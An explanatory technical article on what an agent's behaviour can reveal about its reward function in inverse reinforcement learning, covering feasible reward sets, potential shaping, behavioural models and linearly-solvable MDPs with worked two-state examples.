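# Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning: what behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward function

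## What does it mean to infer a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to achieve. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. Researchers usually assume that it has a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or choice, and that it acts to collect a high total over time. IRL infers the reward function from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for good behaviour.

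Engineers became interested in inferring rewards because many are hard to write down. In chess, a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but there is no obvious formula for scrambling an egg. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the economic and machine-learning literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the largest published application they know of concerns Google Maps. A team fitted a reward model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a psychologist watching a mouse in a maze has the same kind of problem, as does a marketer watching visitors to a website.

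How much it matters to find the right reward depends on the purpose. A wrong reward that yields the right behaviour is good enough for copying a demonstrator, but not for understanding what the demonstrator wants. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write mainly with the second use in mind. Economists also want the right reward so that they can predict what people would do under conditions nobody has yet observed. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation in the rate, so past sales give almost no direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what Danish buyers value and then computed how they would respond to tax rates never used there.

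### Origins

Researchers studied this question before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criterion functions lead to a given optimal policy, and found ways to solve some simple cases. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when a given control law is optimal for some quadratic cost (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed), restricting himself to linear systems with constant coefficients and a single control variable. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, applied Kalman's idea to human operators. They asked what criterion a person steering a machine is optimising, if the person performs optimally. They also saw a difficulty that researchers have worked on ever since. With a suitable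 loss function any control system is optimal, even an unstable one, so they ruled out definitions of optimality that no engineer would accept. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s and later developed dynamic discrete choice, the estimation of preferences from sequences of decisions. In machine learning the problem goes back to Stuart Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* of 1998. Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. They called the large size of that set "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue for every algorithm they proposed.

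### Decision problems and values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function P, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward r. P(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Amin and Singh call an MDP without its reward an environment. The term is useful because in IRL the analyst usually knows the environment but not the reward.

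A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action in each state. An agent following π receives a reward at every step, and its return is the discounted sum of these rewards: the first, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

The state value V(s) is the highest expected return available from state s. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a once in state s and acting optimally ever after. Each determines the other through the Bellman equations:

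Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a)

Because γ is below 1, these equations have exactly one solution. The advantage of an action is A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one, and its size is the expected return lost by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. A policy is optimal if it gives positive probability only to actions with zero advantage, so it can mix actions that tie for best in any proportion. The same quantities can be defined for any policy π, usually with π as a superscript, by assuming that the agent goes on following π instead of acting optimally.

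This section and later ones use an example with two states, 1 and 2. Action a keeps the agent where it is, and action b moves it to the other state. The agent earns a reward of 1 for any action taken in state 2 and 0 for any action taken in state 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

In state 2 the agent can stay put and collect 1 at every step, so V(2) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From state 1 it does best to move to state 2 immediately. The move earns nothing and the agent reaches state 2 one step later, so V(1) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. These are also the action values of the two best actions, Q(2,a) = 10 and Q(1,b) = 9. The value of an inferior action assumes that the agent takes the action once and then acts optimally. Staying in state 1 gives Q(1,a) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Leaving state 2 still earns the 1 for acting there but puts the agent in state 1, so Q(2,b) = 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1.

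| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a (stay) | 0 | 1 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| 1 | b (move) | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | a (stay) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | b (move) | 1 | 1 | 9.1 | −0.9 |

Either mistake lowers the agent's return by 0.9, because the agent spends the next step in state 1 instead of state 2 and misses the reward of 1 it would have received one step later.

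### Three ways to write a reward

The reward in the example depends only on the state, so we can write it as r(s). Ng and Russell used this form in 2000. A reward of the form r(s,a) can also depend on the action, for instance to penalise the agent for the effort of moving. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses this form. The most general of the three forms, r(s,a,s'), can also depend on the next state, s'.

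In a single fixed environment, letting the reward depend on s' adds nothing. Suppose a robot earns 1 whenever it reaches its charger, and the action "drive to the charger" succeeds eight times in ten. Replacing that reward with its expected value, r(s,a) = 0.8, leaves every V and Q unchanged. But the replacement is valid only for that transition function. If the floor becomes slippery and the robot succeeds only five times in ten, the reward for reaching the charger is still 1, but the action's expected reward falls to 0.5. Skalse and Abate keep the dependence on s' because some of their results compare several transition functions.

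An analyst who writes the reward as r(s) assumes, before seeing any behaviour, that the agent does not like or dislike any action for its own sake. Two theorems about the same expert can therefore differ on how much its behaviour reveals about the reward, only because they start from different sets of candidate rewards.

### The inverse problem with unlimited data

A real observer has a finite record of states and actions. The observer can estimate the policy by dividing the number of times the agent took action a in state s by the number of visits to s. Cao and colleagues note that this fraction converges to π(a|s) as the record grows, provided that the agent keeps returning to every state. The same kind of count recovers P(s'|s,a), provided that the agent also keeps trying every action. An expert that sometimes takes inferior actions will keep trying them all, as long as each state is reachable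 from every other. If the expert always takes the single best action, its record doesn't show where the other actions lead, so the observer has to know P from some other source.

Most of the theory skips this estimation step. It assumes that the exact policy π and the environment are known, and studies what can be concluded from them about r. Rawat and Rust describe the economists' version of the question as whether the mapping from the decision problem to the policy is invertible. Assuming that the policy is known exactly separates the uncertainty that comes from a short record, which shrinks as the record gets longer, from the ambiguity that would remain however long the same agent was observed in the same environment.

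### Three models of how the expert acts

Inferring a reward from a policy requires an assumption, called the behavioural model, about how rewards produce policies. Skalse and Abate report that most IRL algorithms use one of three such models.

The simplest assumption is that the expert is optimal, meaning that every action it takes has zero advantage. This is often unrealistic for people, because they make mistakes and act on limited information. It also limits what we can infer from the policy, since an optimal agent takes the best action whether the second-best is nearly as good or disastrous.

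A Boltzmann-rational expert errs, but makes costly errors less often than cheap ones. It picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their optimal action value times a constant β > 0:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σₐ' exp(β Q(s,a'))

When β is close to 0, the expert chooses almost at random, and as β grows, it approaches optimality. In the two-state example, the better action's value is 0.9 higher than the other's in each state, so with β = 1 the expert takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.9)), or about 71 per cent of the time. With β = 5, the expert takes it about 99 per cent of the time.

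The maximum causal entropy (MCE) expert builds randomness into its objective. At each step it receives the reward plus α times the entropy of its own choice, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). This quantity is zero when the expert is certain to take one particular action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The policy that maximises the expected discounted total follows from a "soft" version of the Bellman equations, in which a smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one:

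Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V_soft(s')

V_soft(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))/α)

The last line has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann formula, with 1/α in place of β, so the two models are easy to confuse, but they put different values into the exponential. A Boltzmann-rational expert rates each action as if it would act perfectly from the next step on, although it won't. An MCE expert allows for its own future randomness and counts the entropy bonus as part of its expected return. The two models generally give different policies, but they give the same one in the two-state example because both states offer the same two destinations and the choice of action does not affect the immediate reward. With α = 1, the soft values are about 12.4 and 13.4 rather than 9 and 10, but they are still exactly 1 apart, so the better action again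 has a probability of about 71 per cent.

Skalse and Abate illustrate why an agent might value entropy with a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections. An optimal traveller takes the connections, but one who expects to make occasional mistakes may prefer the direct train, where mistakes do little harm. The entropy term roughly captures this preference. Rawat and Rust are less convinced that people care about the randomness of their own choices. In the economic models they survey, the agent always takes its best option, but each option also has a momentary appeal that the observer cannot see. If these appeals follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and are independent over time, the agent's choices look random to the observer and follow the MCE formula exactly. The same equations therefore describe both a person who chooses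 noisily and a perfectly consistent person whose reasons the observer can only partly see. All three models are crude as psychology, and a later section discusses the consequences of errors in them.

### Identifiable up to a class

In a fixed environment, a behavioural model assigns a policy to each reward, and some rewards get the same policy. Grouping rewards by policy divides all possible rewards into classes, a division that Skalse and Abate call the model's invariance partition. With unlimited data, an analyst can determine which class contains the true reward, but not which reward in that class it is. The reward would be identifiable outright if every class had a single member, but classes are usually larger, so it is identifiable only up to a class. The class corresponding to an observed policy is that policy's feasible reward set.

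Suppose a surveyor can measure the difference in height between any two hills but has no access to sea level. More measurements will make the differences more precise, but the heights can still be identified only up to a constant. Similarly, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that the behaviour of a soft-optimal expert determines the reward only up to potential shaping, which is the addition of γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for an arbitrary function Φ of the state.

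In Skalse and Abate's definition, a policy determines the reward up to a set of transformations if two rewards share that policy exactly when some transformation in the set turns one into the other. A proof must show that these transformations leave the policy unchanged, which establishes only that the class of rewards that produce the policy is at least this large. It must also show that no other reward produces the same policy, which is usually harder.

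A quantity computed from another also inherits its ambiguity about the reward. For example, the Boltzmann-rational policy is a function of Q, so if two rewards have the same Q in some environment, observing the policy there cannot distinguish them. The policy may well lose other information that Q contains.

In the two-state example, suppose an observer knows the environment, the discount factor and that the agent is optimal. The observer sees the agent always move from state 1 to state 2 and then stay there. A reward of 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1 fully explains this behaviour. The identifiability problem is to determine which other rewards would explain it equally well.

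## Which rewards fit an optimal policy?

In the two-state example, let the reward depend only on the state, with r₁ and r₂ the rewards for acting in states 1 and 2. An agent that moves to state 2 and stays there has V(2) = 10r₂ and V(1) = r₁ + 9r₂. From either state it can go to state 1 or state 2, and its immediate reward is the same either way, so going to state 2 is optimal exactly when V(2) ≥ V(1), which simplifies to r₂ ≥ r₁. The original reward, with r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1, satisfies this inequality, but so do r₁ = −3 with r₂ = 7, and r₁ = r₂ = 0.

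### Ng and Russell's inequalities

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell solved the same problem for every finite environment. Take a policy π that picks one action in each state, and treat the reward r as a list of numbers, one per state. Let P_π be the matrix whose row s holds the probability of each next state when the agent follows π in s. Let P_a be the corresponding matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The value of following π satisfies V^π = r + γP_π V^π. Solving for V^π gives

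V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. Now suppose the agent takes action a once and then goes back to following π. Its immediate reward doesn't change, because the reward depends only on the state. The deviation changes only the expected value of the next state, from P_π V^π to P_a V^π. By a standard result in dynamic programming, a policy is optimal exactly when no such one-step deviation improves on it in any state. So π is optimal if and only if

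(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a

with the inequality holding in each row. The analyst knows everything to the left of r, so these are linear inequalities in the rewards, one for each state and each alternative action. An environment with ten states and four actions gives 30 of them. The two-state example gives two, and both reduce to r₂ − r₁ ≥ 0.

Setting r = 0 makes the left-hand side zero, so the zero reward passes the test for every policy in every environment. Every policy is optimal when all of them earn nothing. Amin and Singh point out that an indifferent agent may therefore behave exactly like an agent with a real goal, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would have to misjudge the agent with the goal. Their definition of success requires an algorithm to recover any non-constant reward up to its units and zero point, but allows it to return anything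 if the agent is indifferent.

Requiring strict inequalities for every alternative action rules out the zero reward and makes π the only optimal policy, but it hardly helps. If r satisfies the strict inequalities, so does any positive multiple of r, and the set therefore still contains rewards arbitrarily close to zero.

### The feasible set when rewards depend on actions

Ng and Russell's condition lets an analyst test a proposed reward. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, derive a recipe that generates every feasible reward of the form r(s,a). It follows from rearranging the definition of the advantage:

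r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V(s') + A(s,a)

If the expert is optimal, A(s,a) is zero for every action it takes and zero or negative for the rest. Writing the advantage of an untaken action as −ζ(s,a), with ζ(s,a) ≥ 0, gives

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V(s') if the expert takes a in s

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V(s') − ζ(s,a) if it does not

Every feasible reward therefore has this form. Conversely, any real numbers for V and any non-negative numbers for ζ give a reward that makes the expert optimal. In each state, the largest value of r(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) V(s') over actions is then V(s), and the expert's actions attain it, so V solves the Bellman equations for this reward. Those equations have only one solution, so V is the optimal value function and the expert's actions are optimal.

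The terms in V depend on the environment but not on what the expert does. The expert's behaviour determines only which actions can have a penalty ζ. The penalty can be any size because an optimal expert's choices don't show how much worse the other actions are.

We can find the dimension of the set by counting the free numbers that describe it. With n states, m actions and an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, there are n values and n(m − 1) penalties. The total is nm, which is also the number of entries in the reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) makes this count explicit. Watching such an expert therefore gives only inequalities, which rule out some rewards but leave a set with as many dimensions as the whole space. The inequalities don't fix any entry of the reward, or even an equation between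 entries.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the same set geometrically. Each policy has an occupancy measure, which is the discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Multiplying these counts by the rewards and adding up gives the policy's expected return. A reward therefore defines a direction, and the optimal policies are those whose occupancy measures lie furthest in that direction. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and a policy that never randomises sits at a corner. A whole cone of rewards makes the same policy optimal, just as one corner of a cube stays highest while the cube is tilted through a range of angles. The paper removes the arbitrary scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1. This excludes the zero reward but still allows a reward that is the same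 for every action in every state.

The recipe assumes that the observer knows what the expert does in every state. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) relaxes this by requiring only that the expert's expected return from its starting state is as high as possible. The set of feasible rewards then grows, because the expert's policy in states it never reaches no longer matters. Suppose the agent in the example starts in state 2 and stays there, so it never reaches state 1. A reward under which staying in state 1 is better than leaving can now be feasible, as long as leaving state 2 wouldn't increase the agent's expected return.

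### Four transformations that keep the best policy best

The recipe describes the feasible set for one observed policy. Two rewards are easier to compare directly if we ask which changes to a reward leave its optimal policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate use the following four such changes throughout their analysis.

| Transformation | New reward | Effect on expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | c × r, for some c > 0 | Multiplies it by c for every policy |
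| Constant shift | r + c, for some number c | Adds c/(1 − γ) for every policy |
| Potential shaping | r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), for any function Φ | Subtracts Φ(s₀) for every policy that starts in s₀ |
| S'-redistribution | Any reward with the same expected value for each s and a under P | None |

Each transformation affects all policies alike, so the policy with the highest expected return still has the highest. The rest of the ranking doesn't change either, which matters in a later section. Scaling changes the reward's units, and shifting changes its zero point. In Amin and Singh's example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 after subtracting 1 and dividing by 3.

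Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies because the shaping terms add up to a quantity the agent cannot influence. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. The positive part of each term cancels the negative part of the next, and discounting makes the remainder at the far end vanish. The sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this result in 1999 for any transition function and any distribution of starting states. A constant shift c is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

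The cancellation works because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained by entering it. A bonus without a matching loss can change the behaviour. Suppose a designer adds 2 to the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2, to encourage the agent to go there. An agent that stays in state 2 still gets a return of 10, but it can now do better by repeatedly leaving and coming back, earning 1 for the step out and 0 + 2 for the step back. That cycle has a return of (1 + 0.9 × 2)/(1 − 0.81), or about 14.7.

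S'-redistribution matters only for rewards that depend on the next state. The robot from the earlier example reaches its charger eight times in ten, and gets a reward of 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't. A reward of 0.5 for reaching the charger and 2 for failing has the same expected value, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, even though it rewards failure four times as much as success. At that success rate, the robot's best policy is the same under both rewards. Redistribution can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens.

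### Shaping the two-state example

Potential shaping lowers the value of each state s, and all the action values in that state, by Φ(s), so the advantages don't change. This is why V is arbitrary in the recipe of Metelli and colleagues. Changing V while keeping the penalties ζ fixed is potential shaping. The table shows the original reward of the two-state example and two shaped versions. For both shaped versions, it lists the expected reward for each action, and the last two rows list the resulting values.

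| | Original reward | Shaped with Φ = V | Shaped with Φ(1) = −1, Φ(2) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action a (stay) | 0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| State 1, action b (move) | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| State 2, action a (stay) | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| State 2, action b (move) | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| V(1) | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| V(2) | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Choosing Φ = V turns the reward into the table of advantages. The agent earns 0 for moving from state 1 to state 2 or for staying in state 2, and loses 0.9 for doing anything else. It behaves as before, but state 2 is no longer better than state 1. Both are worth 0, because the agent can avoid the penalties from either. An analyst who inferred this reward might conclude that the agent dislikes two actions and has no preference between the states.

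In the last column, state 1 is now worth more than state 2, because the agent earns 1.9 for leaving it. The agent still goes to state 2 and stays there, because returning to state 1 to earn the 1.9 again would bring a reward of −0.9 and mean missing the reward for staying.

Neither shaped reward is a function of the state alone, so the inequality r₂ ≥ r₁ seemed to rule them out. The conclusion that the agent likes state 2 at least as much as state 1 therefore depends on the state-only assumption.

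### All rewards with the same optimal policies

Two rewards can have the same optimal policy even if the four transformations can't turn one into the other. For example, in the reward shaped with Φ = V, the penalties for staying in state 1 and for leaving state 2 are both 0.9. Changing them to 100 and 0.01 respectively leaves the optimal policy the same, but no combination of scaling, shifting, shaping and redistribution produces this change, because all of them preserve the ratio between the two penalties.

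Skalse and Abate close the gap with optimality-preserving transformations. Such a transformation links r to a new reward r' if there is some function ψ of the state for which

Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) [r'(s,a,s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under r. They prove that two rewards have all the same optimal policies in a given environment if and only if an optimality-preserving transformation links them. The argument is the one behind the recipe for the feasible set. The inequality makes ψ the optimal value function of r', and the amount by which the left-hand side falls short of ψ(s) is the penalty ζ(s,a). The equality condition adds a requirement: the penalty must be strictly positive for every action that isn't optimal under r.

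That requirement makes sense only if the observer knows all of the expert's optimal actions. A commuter who always takes the tram may do so because the bus is slower, or because the two are equally good and the commuter has settled on the tram. If we know that the commuter uses every option that ties for best, the bus must be worse. Without that knowledge, the penalty for taking the bus could be zero. Seeing only one of several optimal policies therefore leaves more rewards possible than knowing them all, including the zero reward, which makes all actions tie. Metelli and colleagues allow for such ties, which is why their ζ can be zero.

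An optimal expert that takes two different actions in the same state reveals more about its reward than one that always takes the same action there, because both actions must have zero advantage. This adds an equation that reduces the dimension of the feasible set by one. How often the expert takes each action adds no further information, because an optimal agent can mix tied actions in any proportion. For this reason, an error in the estimated policy affects the feasible set only if it changes which actions the expert appears to take, as Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) find in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

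### How early algorithms chose one reward

Most early algorithms returned a single reward, so they needed a rule for picking one from the set. Ng and Russell preferred the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from its alternatives. As lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain, this is the reward that satisfies the inequalities with the largest total gap, over all states, between the value of the expert's action and the values of the others. Doubling the reward doubles the gap, so the problem has no solution without a limit Rmax on the size of the rewards. To favour simple rewards that are zero in most states, Ng and Russell also subtracted a penalty from the total gap, equal to λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The result is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

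For state-only rewards in the two-state example, the gap in each state is r₂ − r₁ (apart from a constant factor). With Rmax = 1, the programme maximises

2(r₂ − r₁) − λ(|r₁| + |r₂|)

If λ is below 2, the answer is r₁ = −1 and r₂ = 1. This is the original reward doubled and then shifted down by 1, so the heuristic recovers the right reward up to scale and an additive constant. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the gap and the answer is the zero reward, which is the simplest explanation of any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

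The success with a small λ is due in large part to the restriction to state-only rewards, which leaves few candidates. Suppose we apply the largest-gap rule, without the penalty, to rewards of the form r(s,a) between −1 and 1. The rule selects the reward that gives 1 for staying in state 2 and −1 for everything else. The agent's behaviour is still optimal under this reward, but leaving state 2 reduces its expected return by 3.8 and staying in state 1 reduces it by 1.8. Under the original reward, the two mistakes reduce expected return equally. The agent's behaviour gives no evidence that one mistake is more than twice as bad as the other, and a longer record of the same behaviour would not correct the error.

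Later algorithms used other criteria, such as maximum entropy, which can lead to different rewards for the same expert. Metelli and colleagues describe an IRL algorithm as a choice function, which takes an environment and a policy and returns one member of the feasible set. A choice function recovers the true reward only if that reward has the property the function selects for. This is plausible in some applications. For example, a person solving a maze probably cares about the exit and little else, so it is reasonable to prefer rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The largest-gap rule is harder to justify because it assumes that an agent's reward makes its choices as clear-cut as possible, whereas people often choose between options that are nearly equally good.

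Choosing the wrong reward does little harm if the aim is to copy the expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars. A policy that accumulates as much of each feature as the expert's policy earns the same return under any weights, so the learner can match the expert without knowing which weights are right. They acknowledge that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but it produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under that reward. For analysts who want the reward itself, Metelli and colleagues proposed in 2021 to estimate the whole set of feasible rewards and leave the choice of a single reward as a separate decision.

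## Why did Dvijotham and Todorov find a unique cost?

The analyst may not need a rule for choosing among rewards if the decision problem is a linearly-solvable Markov decision process (LMDP). In *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) showed how to recover an expert's policy, value function and cost function from its behaviour, and stated that the policy uniquely determines the other two. They use costs instead of rewards, so the agent tries to keep its total cost low. Todorov had introduced LMDPs a few years earlier to make ordinary control problems easier to solve.

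### An agent that sets its own odds

In an ordinary MDP, the agent picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next states. In an LMDP, the agent in state s directly chooses the distribution π(s'|s) over next states. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) explains that this choice must itself carry a cost, because otherwise the agent would jump to the lowest-cost state.

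The price depends on the passive dynamics p(s'|s), which are the probabilities of the next states when the agent does nothing. For a pendulum they come from gravity and random disturbances. In a grid, the usual choice is a random walk. At each step the agent pays

q(s) + Σₛ' π(s'|s) log(π(s'|s)/p(s'|s))

The state cost q(s) measures how undesirable state s is. The second term is the control cost, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from p. It is zero if the agent follows the passive dynamics p, and it grows as π moves further from p. The agent can't use a transition that has zero probability under p, because the divergence would be infinite.

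Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, illustrates the trade-off with a coin. Heads costs 1, tails costs 0, and the coin is fair unless the agent biases it. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average. Forcing it to land tails every time removes the state cost but adds a control cost of log 2, or about 0.69. The agent does best by lowering the probability of heads to 0.27, which reduces the expected total cost to 0.38.

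When costs continue into the future, the agent also has to consider where each transition leads. Let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards, which is −V(s) in the notation of the earlier sections. Suppose first that the task ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and that there is no discounting. Then

v(s) = q(s) + min over π of Σₛ' π(s'|s) [log(π(s'|s)/p(s'|s)) + v(s')]

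Todorov defines the desirability of a state as z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which is high where future costs are low. With this definition, the expression in square brackets becomes log(π(s'|s) / (p(s'|s) z(s'))). This looks like a KL divergence of π from the products p(s'|s) z(s'), except that these products do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, G(s) = Σₛ' p(s'|s) z(s'), turns them into a proper distribution and leaves a term −log G(s) outside the minimum. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The optimal policy is therefore

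π(s'|s) = p(s'|s) z(s') / G(s)

The agent takes the passive odds and tilts them towards desirable states. Substituting this policy back gives v(s) = q(s) − log G(s), or equivalently

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σₛ' p(s'|s) z(s')

This version of the Bellman equation is linear in z, which gives the LMDP its name. A computer can solve it as a system of linear equations, without searching over actions.

### From behaviour back to costs

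We can also run the formula for the policy backwards. Dividing π(s'|s) by p(s'|s) gives z(s')/G(s), and G(s) is the same for every successor of s. It cancels when we compare two successors i and j:

[π(i|s)/p(i|s)] / [π(j|s)/p(j|s)] = z(i)/z(j) = exp(v(j) − v(i))

Suppose the passive dynamics lead from s to i or j with probability 0.5 each, and the expert goes to i with probability 0.8 and to j with probability 0.2. The ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The first is 4 times the second, so v(j) − v(i) = log 4, or about 1.39. The expert's expected total cost from j onward is therefore about 1.39 higher than from i.

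One state reveals the value differences among its own successors. If another state has successors j and k, it reveals the difference between j and k, and adding the two differences gives the one between i and k. Overlapping successor sets can link values across the whole state space in this way. The state cost then follows from an explicit formula, which Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) give in their chapter *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*:

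q(s) = v(s) + log Σₛ' p(s'|s) exp(−v(s'))

The two-state example from the earlier sections shows how much this adds. If the passive dynamics lead to either state with probability 0.5, the KL divergence of π from them is log 2 minus the entropy of π. The agent in this LMDP is therefore the MCE expert with α = 1, which chooses state 2 about 71 per cent of the time. Discounting multiplies v(s') by γ in the formulas, so the log odds of choosing state 2, which are 0.9, equal 0.9 × (v(1) − v(2)), and the value difference is 1. Both states have the same successors and the same passive odds, so the sum in the formula for q is the same for both, and q(1) − q(2) is also 1. This matches the gap between the original rewards of 0 and 1, whereas an optimal expert in the same environment revealed only that r₂ ≥ r₁.

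### What "unique" leaves open

The ratios give differences in v but not its level, so we can add a constant c to every value without changing the policy. The effect on q depends on how the agent adds up its costs.

In a first-exit problem, which ends at a terminal state, the constant cancels in the formula for q: the first term rises by c and the logarithm falls by c. Only the terminal costs change, because the value of a terminal state is its cost. In an average-cost problem, the agent goes on forever and minimises its cost per step. The formula for q then has an extra term, the average cost itself, and the policy does not reveal it. In a discounted problem, minimising the right-hand side with γv(s') in place of v(s') gives

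q(s) = v(s) + log Σₛ' p(s'|s) exp(−γv(s'))

Here adding c to every v raises the first term by c and lowers the second by γc.

| Problem | Effect on q of adding c to every v | What remains free in q |
|---|---|---|
| First-exit | Terminal costs rise by c, other costs stay the same | Nothing, if the analyst knows one terminal cost |
| Average-cost | None | A constant, because the average cost is unknown |
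| Discounted | Every cost rises by (1 − γ)c | A constant |

An agent that can end its task reveals more because a cost on every step gives it a reason to finish sooner. An agent that can never stop incurs that cost whatever it does. Dvijotham and Todorov require q to be non-negative, which sets a lower bound on the constant but does not determine it.

The discounted equation in the 2010 paper has an error in an exponent. With z(s) = exp(−γv(s)), the derivation gives z(s) raised to the power 1/γ on the left-hand side, but the paper has the power −γ. Todorov's 2009 article defines z without the γ, and its equation agrees with the derivation. The error does not affect the uniqueness result, but costs computed from the printed equation would be wrong.

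The successor sets must overlap for the cost to be unique even up to a constant. If the passive dynamics allow only one successor of s, the agent has to go there, so its behaviour in s reveals nothing about the cost. On a one-way ring of states, every cost function leads to the same behaviour.

The linking can also fail when the agent has plenty of choice. If an agent on a chessboard must move one square up, down, left or right at each step, it always lands on a square of the other colour. Each successor set therefore contains only one colour, and no ratio relates a black square to a white one. In a discounted problem, we can add d to the cost of every black square and subtract γd from the cost of every white one without changing the agent's behaviour. Allowing diagonal moves as well removes the ambiguity, because some successor sets then contain both colours.

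In general, we can link two states whenever some third state can lead to both. Each group of states connected by these links has its own free constant, so only one constant remains free if the links connect all the states. A starting state to which the agent can never return forms a group by itself. The agent has already incurred that state's cost when it makes its first choice, so the choice doesn't depend on the cost.

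### Where the uniqueness comes from

An LMDP avoids the ambiguity described in the previous section because it has fewer unknown costs than the policy has independent probabilities. Suppose there are 100 states with eight successors each. The policy gives seven independent probabilities per state, or 700 in total, and the analyst needs to recover only 100 state costs. The policy of an MCE expert with eight actions per state also gives 700 numbers, but a reward of the form r(s,a) has 800 unknown values. This leaves 100 free numbers, one per state, by the counting argument of Cao and colleagues.

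The LMDP is also testable because there are more observations than unknowns. If i and j are both successors of two different states, the behaviour in each state gives a value for the ratio z(i)/z(j), and no state cost explains the behaviour if the two values differ.

The analyst buys this uniqueness with three assumptions, starting with the form of the cost. *KL-learning* (2011) studies a version of the problem in which each transition has its own cost c(s'|s). Solving that version for the cost, with discounting, gives

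c(s'|s) = v(s) − γv(s') − log(π(s'|s)/p(s'|s))

Any function v now yields a cost that explains the policy, and changing v is potential shaping. Requiring the cost to depend on s alone removes this freedom, because the right-hand side must then be the same for every successor s', which fixes the differences in v between those successors. The theorem is consistent with the earlier results about shaping because Dvijotham and Todorov exclude shaped costs from the candidates before they look at any data.

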